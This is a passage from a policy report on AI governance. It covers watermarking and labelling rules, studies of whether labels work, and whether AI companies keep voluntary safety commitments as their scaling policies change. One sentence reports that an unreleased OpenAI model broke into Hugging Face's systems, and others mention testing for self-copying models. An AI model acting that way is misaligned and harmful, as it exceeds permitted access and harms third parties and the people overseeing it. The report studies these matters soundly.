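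The Chinese rules give platforms a central role that the EU's marking duty does not. Garina reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines generally don't count a platform as a deployer when it only hosts or spreads content that others have made. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. But Article 50 of the AI Act requires the person who posts a deepfake to label it, and someone who posts one to deceive people has no intention of doing so.

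### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers and 219 its section for deployers, according to the European Commission's list. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia. Amazon, Apple, xAI, Adobe, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, Stability AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance are missing. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, signed only as a provider.

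Companies that have not signed still have to obey Article 50 if people in the EU use their systems, and they may still mark their output. Adobe, for example, helped to found C2PA, and its image generator did better than any other in the most thorough survey so far.

### How many image generators leave a mark

For that survey, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the duty applied. They took most of them from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and the rest from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They requested at least two images from each generator, using a harmless prompt ("A PhD student") and one that asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's. If a system refused the second prompt, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht.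 They then searched the files for metadata, C2PA records and any watermark with a public detector, and read each provider's documentation.

Nineteen of the 50 systems, or 38%, used some machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark (Google's Gemini used both). Nine systems added a visible mark, but in five of these the user could switch it off or pay to remove it. Adobe's Firefly was the only system with both a machine-readable mark on all its images and a visible mark that the user couldn't turn off.

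Eight of the ten companies that had built both the model and the app marked their images, but only 11 of the other 40 systems did. Most of those 40 were apps and websites built on someone else's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs provide an open-source watermark with their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues often couldn't find it in the output of apps that used those models. The five open models they tried through Hugging Face's standard interface produced images with no mark.

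Two images per system is a small sample, and the researchers could not test for a secret watermark without a public detector, so a company that marked its images without saying so would have counted as a failure. The figures are also from 2025, when no company was breaking the law by leaving out a mark. They are most useful for showing where enforcement will be hard. A regulator can write to ten large developers but will struggle with hundreds of small apps, many of them run from outside the EU. Of the 40 systems in the survey that came from search results and the App Store, only three had a provider in an EU country.

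### How many providers offer a working detector

In August 2026, the human rights group WITNESS and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested the detectors that providers offer to the public. They chose thirteen companies with enough traffic to fall under California's law: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. They left out Anthropic because Claude doesn't make photorealistic images or video.

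Seven of the thirteen companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the companies that had one, only one detector recognised every image from its own company's generator. This was an easy test because each detector had to find only its own company's mark.

A company without a detector in August was not necessarily in breach of EU rules, because the EU gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. California allowed no such delay, and Indicator describes the seven as apparently in breach of current obligations. The test covered only large companies, which have the money to build a detector, so smaller providers are unlikely to have done better.

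### Text: marks that most readers can't check

The gap between marking and checking is widest for text. Anthropic now lists 19 Claude models that carry the text watermark, from the old Opus 3 to the new Fable 5.2. The mark is present wherever the company offers Claude, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. This marking goes further than the law requires because it also covers readers outside the EU.

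Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to check a file for the company's Content Credentials. But its text detector is in "private preview", open on application to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to some business customers with their own compliance duties. Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time.

OpenAI also restricts its text detector, and it marks text by default only in the EU. For images, it offers a public tool for checking its marks, and Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* cites the marks and the tool as an example of how to comply. Even readers in the EU can encounter unmarked ChatGPT text. If someone in Ohio generates an article with ChatGPT and a person in Lyon reads it online, the article probably has no mark for even a perfect detector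 to find.

There are good reasons to keep a text detector semi-private. Unlimited queries would help attackers evade it, as Nemecek and colleagues warned, and an untrained user may mistake a weak match for proof. But restricting access puts individuals at a disadvantage. A university can apply to Anthropic for access and check a student's essay, while the student who wants to contest the result has no right to run the same test. In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, Byrne (2026) reports that Aaronson, who designed OpenAI's first text watermark, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detectors.

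### What platforms do with the marks

Most people see AI content on social platforms and will never upload it to a detector, so they depend on the platform to read the mark and show a label. But as Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, many platforms automatically strip metadata from uploaded images, along with any mark it contains. They do this to save bandwidth and to protect users' privacy (a photo's metadata can include where someone took it).

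In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a single video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credentials, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to click to see. In the same month, Indicator published an audit of more than 500 AI-generated posts across several large platforms and found labels on only about 30% of them. Some of the unlabelled posts came from tools made by the platforms' own parent companies.

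Both tests are more than a year old and predate the EU and California duties, so platforms may have improved since. But the missing labels were not mainly a failure of watermarking, since the Sora video carried a valid signed record when it was uploaded and seven platforms still told viewers nothing. Better watermarks will not fix that unless platforms check for them, and California's 2027 rule and China's existing one are meant to make them do so.

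A platform could also remove or demote marked content. Edwards cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 which reported that no major platform was yet filtering by watermark. She worries that platforms will eventually treat a mark, or the lack of one, as evidence that content is deceptive or untrue. A mark can't support that conclusion, but experiments suggest that readers sometimes draw it.

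### Does an AI label make a message less persuasive?

The EU's label for AI-written text on public matters is supposed to make readers more wary. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message arguing for a position on a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

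The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so this was not because they ignored or doubted the labels.

A sample of this size could miss a small effect, and the phrase "expert AI model" may have sounded like a recommendation. Still, the result makes sense, because a reader can weigh an argument about student athletes without knowing who made it, and learning that a machine wrote it reveals no flaw in the reasoning. The labels in this experiment succeeded in telling people where the text came from, but did almost nothing to protect them from being persuaded.

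### Does a warning cancel out a deepfake?

A fake video is different, because its power depends on people thinking the event happened. A viewer who learns that it is fake has good reason to disregard it entirely. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, that tested whether people do so. Participants watched a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first received a warning that the video was fake. Afterwards, everyone judged whether the person was guilty.

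Warnings helped, but many people still relied on the confession, including people who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. Psychologists had already found the same effect with written misinformation, which continues to influence people's judgments after they accept a correction. One explanation is that people remember a vivid scene better than the warning that came with it.

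The samples were small, and the participants knew nothing else about the person on screen. People judging a familiar politician have other evidence and may be influenced less. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers had a reason for showing them a confession. But these warnings were clearer than most real labels. They came before the video and referred to it specifically, whereas the label on YouTube's copy of the Sora clip was hidden in the description. A small icon in the corner of a screen is unlikely to work better than an explicit warning.

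The design of the icon matters somewhat. The EU has published three optional icons, for fully AI-generated content, AI-modified content and general use. Freshfields reports that in user tests across several member states, people noticed and understood the icons significantly better when a word such as "modified" appeared beside them. Those tests measured whether people understood the label. People have to understand a label for it to change their beliefs, but it may not change them even then.

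### Do labels lower trust in true content?

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 4,976 participants in the US and the UK. Labelling a news headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The drop was about a third as large as the one from labelling a headline "false".

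This label therefore lowered belief in both true and false stories, so it didn't help people tell them apart. The second experiment showed that this happened because people took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written the whole story with no human supervision. When the researchers explained that AI had played a smaller part, the drop in belief mostly disappeared.

Altay and Gilardi's finding seems to conflict with that of Gallegos and colleagues, whose label had no significant effect on perceived accuracy. The material may explain the difference. Readers have little besides the source to judge a headline by, while a policy message gives them reasons. Altay and Gilardi also had three times as many participants, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

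The penalty gives publishers a reason to avoid the label. A newspaper that uses AI carefully and says so will lose some of its readers' trust in accurate stories, and it can avoid the label by having an editor take responsibility for the text. The EU's separate "modified" icon might soften the penalty because it corrects the assumption behind it. Claude's watermark can't show whether AI modified a text or generated it. If platforms eventually turn text watermarks into visible labels, a careful writer who used Claude for a translation could get the label that readers trust least.

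### Do unlabelled fakes become more believable?

Research on fact-checking supports Lisinska and Castro's warning that people who expect labels may take an unmarked fake for the real thing. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, with 5,271 and 1,568 participants. In the second, people who saw no warnings said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. Another group, who saw a "FALSE" stamp on some of the false headlines, said they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

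Each stamp lowered sharing by about 14 points, and each missing stamp raised it by about 6. As a rough estimate, if those effects stayed constant, stamps would reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if they reached more than about 32% of them. The October 2025 audit of platforms found labels on about 30% of AI posts.

That comparison calls for caution, because a "FALSE" stamp is much stronger than an AI label, which doesn't accuse anyone of lying. The boost for unlabelled content also probably shrinks when labels are rare, because people don't come to expect them. The danger may be greatest when labelling works fairly well, so that viewers have learned to rely on it but the most determined deceivers still avoid it. The EU could well be in that position in a few years, with large developers marking all their output while small apps and open models produce unmarked content.

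Pennycook and colleagues also found that adding a verification stamp to some true headlines stopped the unstamped false ones from gaining credibility, presumably because a missing stamp had become ambiguous. This supports Lisinska and Castro's proposal to attach provenance records to authentic content as well. Viewers would then notice photographs that carry a camera's signed record, without trusting or suspecting others just because they lack one. Platforms would still have to keep the records and show them.

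### What would settle the question

Whether people can check the marks is easier to settle than whether labels change what they believe. Researchers could repeat the survey of 50 image generators now that the EU's grace period is over, and repeat the detector test after the interoperability deadline in February 2027. The detector test should use ordinary people instead of specialists. Researchers could give several hundred volunteers a mixture of marked, unmarked and human-made files, without saying which company made what, and count how many reach the right answer within five minutes. If most succeed with images, the duty to provide detectors is working for images. The trial can't begin for text until providers let the public use their detectors.

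Platforms need a separate audit. Every few months, researchers would upload files with known marks and record which marks survive and which labels appear on a phone screen without a click. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* states that the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and the audit results could inform those reviews.

Testing whether labels change belief requires a field experiment, because people pay more attention to labels in a survey than when scrolling through a feed. A large platform could show labels to a random share of its users for several months and vary how much of the AI content it labels, say 10%, 30% or 90%. Researchers would then ask users about specific claims they had seen and compare belief in labelled fakes, unlabelled fakes, labelled true content and real footage. A legal requirement to label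 would be justified if belief in labelled fakes fell well below belief in labelled true content and unlabelled fakes gained no credibility. If belief in everything labelled fell by the same amount, labels would mainly penalise people for using AI openly. If unlabelled fakes gained credibility at 30% coverage but not at 90%, legislators would have good reason to put the labelling duty on platforms, as China has done, because coverage will never get that high if it depends on posters who want to deceive.

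## Do companies keep promises that nobody enforces?

AI companies face no fines for breaking the promises they made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and no government checks whether the companies keep them. The evidence comes mostly from outsiders who have compared the promises with what each company later published.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. Seven had signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the original text. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, the three indicators were whether the company describes how it secures the weights, whether it has a programme for detecting insider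 threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it.

Two researchers separately looked for proof in documents each company had published by 31 December 2024, and gave one point if they found it and none if they didn't. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For instance, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without defining what would count as doing so. Meta got that point for its partnerships with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

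The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its dangers) | 35% |
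| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for weight security, 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, because they score Palantir inconsistently. In the text, they count Palantir among eleven companies with no points, which leaves a total of 8 points out of 48. In their score table, Palantir gets all three points, which raises the total to 11. The lower figure fits the written analysis better, since they also write that no company got full marks. With either figure, weight security ranks last and the overall average rounds to 53%.

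The 92% average for provenance overstates how well companies kept that promise. It covers only audio and images, and half of the 16 companies had no models that produced either, so they received full scores by default. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Without the default scores, the overall average across commitments drops from 53% to 50%.

Even the 84% figure shows only that companies had described a marking system. The survey in the last section examined the images themselves and found marks in those from only 38% of generators, though many of the generators surveyed came from small firms that had made no commitments to the White House.

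### What the scores can't show

The scores are based on public documents, which are a poor guide to what companies do in private. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and they have good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights. A score of zero could therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. Scores can also be too high, because companies earned points for what they had written, and nobody checked whether their staff followed it.

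Companies also earned some points for things they would have done anyway. All 16 reported what their models can do, for example, which helps sell the models. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed, so they couldn't test whether signing changed companies' behaviour. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it regardless.

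The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The July group had only two months' head start, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its ordinary business practices already fitted the promises better. The date of signing probably mattered less than the kind of company. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average.

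The most important promises for capable systems, those on testing and security, have some of the lowest scores in the table. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every danger on the White House's list, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They were also the only two that could show they had given the government non-public information, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

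The overall percentage understates this weakness because every indicator counts equally. Public reporting has seven indicators and weight security has three, so a company that publishes a lot can get a respectable total even if it protects its weights poorly.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The central promise from Seoul is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the sixteen companies agreed to release details of their risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published detailed policies before Seoul, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research group that first proposed such policies in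 2023.

By March 2025, the month after the French summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI had joined the three early publishers. The count was still ten in December 2025. Of the other six, METR had found nothing from Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

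So more than a third of the companies had not clearly kept the simplest part of the promise ten months after the deadline.

The frameworks that exist get low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria, covering how companies identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and gave Anthropic's 34%. Anthropic's 80% for the White House promises isn't comparable, because the White House scores measure whether a company could show that it had done what it said, and a company can do well on that by promising little. The framework scores measure how good the plan is.

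In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU, but some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute campaigns on extinction risk and may grade companies strictly. Its observation about timing is harder to dismiss, and suggests that companies improved their voluntary documents partly because the law was about to require something similar.

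### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

A framework restrains a company only if its terms are still in force when a model triggers them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Each level required stricter safeguards. If the company couldn't meet them in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", and it would manage its finances so that it could afford to. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

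In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own, because accepting that excuse would encourage a "race to the bottom". Anthropic could substantially loosen the policy only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

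The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the terms changed after that:

- **October 2024.** Anthropic lengthened one of the intervals that trigger full testing from three months to six. It also stopped treating early signs of autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made them a reason for more testing. It added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.
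- **March 2025.** The company dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.
- **May 2025.** Anthropic put its level-3 safeguards into force for the first time. In the same month, it decided that they need not protect model weights from sophisticated insiders.
- **February 2026.** Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do.

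Anthropic gave reasons for each change. For example, it found that testing every three months took up staff time that could have gone into developing better tests. The promise to pause remained in all the early revisions. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still said it would stop training a model that needed stronger security than was in place and, as a last resort, delete the weights.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old promise, the company publishes a roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" and, every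 three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It concedes that this "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

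In a separate account, Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds had also turned out to be unclear. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't use those tests to show whether the risk is low or high. Laboratory trials are slower, and more powerful models are available by the time a trial finishes. A single company may also be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. RAND, a research institute, has described security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

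The same account gives the best evidence that the policy changed something. To meet its level-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but the account is specific and fits the rest of the record. Anthropic kept the promise while the safeguards were manageable, and withdrew it when it expected the next ones to be too burdensome to carry out alone.

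It is unclear whether Anthropic broke a promise by revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. But the post accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy binding more than a dozen times. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but gives it credit for doing so openly instead of quietly breaking them later.

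Anthropic changed the rule before reaching the levels at which it expected the rule to become a burden. An audit that checked only whether the company followed its current policy could therefore have missed the most important change.

### How OpenAI's framework changed

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said then that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. This limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

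OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the "not above medium" limit with two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice. The change is modest because the old limit also depended on OpenAI's opinion of its own safeguards. But it is harder for outsiders to hold the company to "sufficient" than to "not above medium", which they could at least quote back to it.

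In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The older framework remained the foundation.

The hardest test so far came that summer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Another unreleased model had already broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused two weeks of training intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also halted much of its Astra and cyber research until the work could meet a tougher security standard. At the same time, it announced it was rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023.

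When a company stops expensive work without a court order, that is strong evidence that these promises are not only for show. It is hard to tell how much the promise contributed to the decision. OpenAI said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, but a company with no framework might also have paused after its model hacked another firm. The pause alone also doesn't show whether the framework will become stricter or looser, since a threshold could change in either direction if the company rewrites it when a model reaches it.

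### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 revision also introduced a clause under which the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others.

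In its current policy, Anthropic promises to hold back in only two situations. If it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but doesn't promise one.

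These clauses have a reasonable basis. If a careless developer already offers a dangerous capability, a careful developer that withholds it loses customers and prevents little harm. People will also expect a company to break a promise that would require it to ruin itself for no benefit.

Each exception can justify the next. Suppose a company relaxes its safeguards after a rival does, because it considers the resulting 5% rise in overall risk too small to matter. The next company measures its own 5% from the new, higher level. After ten such steps the risk is 63% higher, although each step looked too small to matter. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this down, but it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the behaviour of the least careful developer.

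The EU's AI Office discussed these "marginal-risk" clauses on 17 July 2026 with companies that had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from the marking code. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the Office said companies could invoke the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards. If a rival's reckless release counts as exceptional, companies could end up invoking the clauses regularly, because fierce competition is normal in this industry.

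### Why a company might relax first

The table shows the incentive behind these clauses. Two companies, A and B, have each promised to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. The numbers are invented, and each pair gives the outcome's value to A, then to B.

| | B keeps its promise | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A relaxes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B keeps its promise, company A gets 4 points by relaxing its safeguards and 3 by keeping its promise too. If B relaxes, A gets 1 by relaxing and 0 by keeping its promise. A is always one point better off if it relaxes, and the same is true of B. So both relax and get 1 point each, though each would have got 3 if both had kept their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the public, who would suffer most of the harm if the safeguards turned out to matter.

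Penalties change the result if a company expects to lose more than the one point it gains by breaking its promise. If monitors catch only one breach in four, the penalty must exceed 4 points, but if they catch four in five, it only needs to exceed 1.25. Better monitoring can therefore make up for weaker penalties, but a system needs both to deter anyone, and the White House commitments had neither.

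Reputation can replace a formal penalty if the companies face the same choice again and again. If company A breaks its promise once and company B never trusts it again, A gains one point now but loses two in every later round. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile as long as A values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. If B takes two rounds to notice, that threshold rises to about 58%. Secrecy therefore weakens reputation, because it delays detection. Reputation also has less effect if companies believe that whoever leads now will win for good, because later rounds then hardly count.

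A rival clause can help. If B knows that A will relax as soon as B does, B has less reason to relax first, because it can't keep its 4 points for long. This only works if A can see what B is doing. If A wrongly believes that B has relaxed, both can end up with 1 point.

The table also assumes that each company would like to beat a careful rival by being careless. A company that fears a catastrophe may not. If both 4s become 2s, A prefers to keep its promise whenever B does, and relaxes only if B relaxes. Such companies would keep their promises without penalties if they had proof that the others were keeping theirs. Anthropic's latest policy describes a company in this position. Critics suspect that Anthropic's incentives are closer to those in the original table, and the public record is consistent with both views.

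### What happened in the chemical industry

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two further weaknesses of voluntary programmes. The worst performers may join to improve their image, and members may adopt the rules on paper without making the effort to follow them. Researchers had a rare chance to measure both in the US chemical industry.

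A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members set their own targets, as AI companies do under the Seoul commitments, and graded their own progress each year. The association expelled nobody for falling short.

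In 2000, King and Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. US factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox had figures for 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they expected for its size and type of product.

Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to join the programme. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the simplest comparison they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members.

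The study has weak points. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start, and the data don't cover accidents or worker safety. The programme may also have helped by drawing public attention to the firms outside it, which did improve faster after 1990.

But the comparison group makes this much better evidence than any score of AI companies so far. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who had looked only at members would have seen large improvements and given Responsible Care the credit. The White House scores have no comparison group, because they cover only companies that signed. AI also has no equivalent of the emissions register, which gave researchers data on what the factories released as well as what their owners had written down.

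The first AI companies to sign voluntary commitments at the White House mostly have the best records of published safety work. This is an encouraging difference from the chemical industry, where the most polluting firms were the keenest to join a voluntary program.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a programme in the American nuclear power industry, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The industry ran that programme too, but a federal regulator could act on its findings. The industry body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a company, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people independent of the industry who can find out what its members do.

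Responsible Care later moved in that direction. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the association had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with directly helping to improve the programme. A weak voluntary scheme can therefore get stronger, but in this case it took more than ten years and outsiders with good data.

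### The antitrust problem

Companies could try to solve the problem in the payoff table themselves, by agreeing to hold back together and punishing anyone who cheats. Competition law makes that risky. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far members of an industry can penalize one another, which is partly why the chemical association had no strong penalties for its members.

AI companies ran into the same difficulty in September 2026, after several of their leaders publicly backed a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that this support was an illegal agreement between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said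 that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

The subscribers' claim is still only an allegation, and publicly supporting a policy is very different from secretly agreeing to restrict supply. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the most useful kind of joint promise. A company can safely promise to restrain itself, but the payoff table suggests it will struggle to keep that promise if its rivals don't do the same. A promise conditional on rivals' restraint is easier to keep, but it may look more like coordination to a plaintiff. Governments can avoid this dilemma by setting the terms and penalties themselves, as they would under proposals for mandatory pacing.

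### What would settle the question

The White House scores would be much more informative if inspectors with confidential access repeated the scoring. They could check a sample of the 30 indicators inside each company and at comparable developers that never signed. If signatories did more than the other developers, and had started doing so after they signed, that would suggest the promises had some effect. If both groups had similar practices, the scores would mostly reflect company size and how much each company publishes.

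Researchers can already begin a second test using the companies' own changelogs. For every threshold in every framework, they would record whether the company applied the safeguard, paused, or rewrote the threshold as a model approached it, and whether any rewrite made the rule stricter or looser. The few cases so far are mixed. Anthropic applied its level-3 safeguards in 2025 and withdrew its promise to pause in 2026, and OpenAI both paused and began a rewrite in the same summer. If companies loosen most thresholds in the year before a model reaches them, governments should treat frameworks only as statements of current intention.

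An independent body could help settle the disagreement over rival clauses by verifying the safeguards of all the leading developers and sharing the results among them. Companies that want to be careful and worry only that their rivals won't be should then keep their safeguards without any threat of punishment. If they relaxed them despite proof that their rivals were keeping theirs, the original payoff table would be right, and only penalties would make companies keep their promises.

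## What do disclosure forms reveal, and does anyone act on them?

Most of the evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises comes from documents the companies chose to publish. The law now requires some of these documents, so a company can no longer simply stop publishing them when the news is bad. But the forms differ in what they require and who can read them.

### What companies must disclose, and to whom

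| Form | Main contents | Who receives it | Deadline | Penalty and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | Design, size, training process, data, computing and energy use | Regulators on request; in part, companies building on the model | Ready when the model goes on sale in the EU | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; the form is optional, the duty behind it is binding |
| EU training-data summary | Kinds, amounts and sources of training data | The public | When the model goes on sale in the EU | Same fines, possible since August 2026 |
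| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports | The public; the state for incidents and internal use | At release; 15 days for most incidents | Up to $1 million per violation; in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus disclosures filed with a state office | The public and the state | 72 hours for most incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; in force from January 2027 |
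| G7 reporting framework | Answers to a questionnaire on risks, security and governance | The public, through the OECD | Set by the OECD | None; voluntary |
| System card | Test results and safeguards for one model | The public | Usually at release | None of its own, though SB 53 now requires some of the contents |

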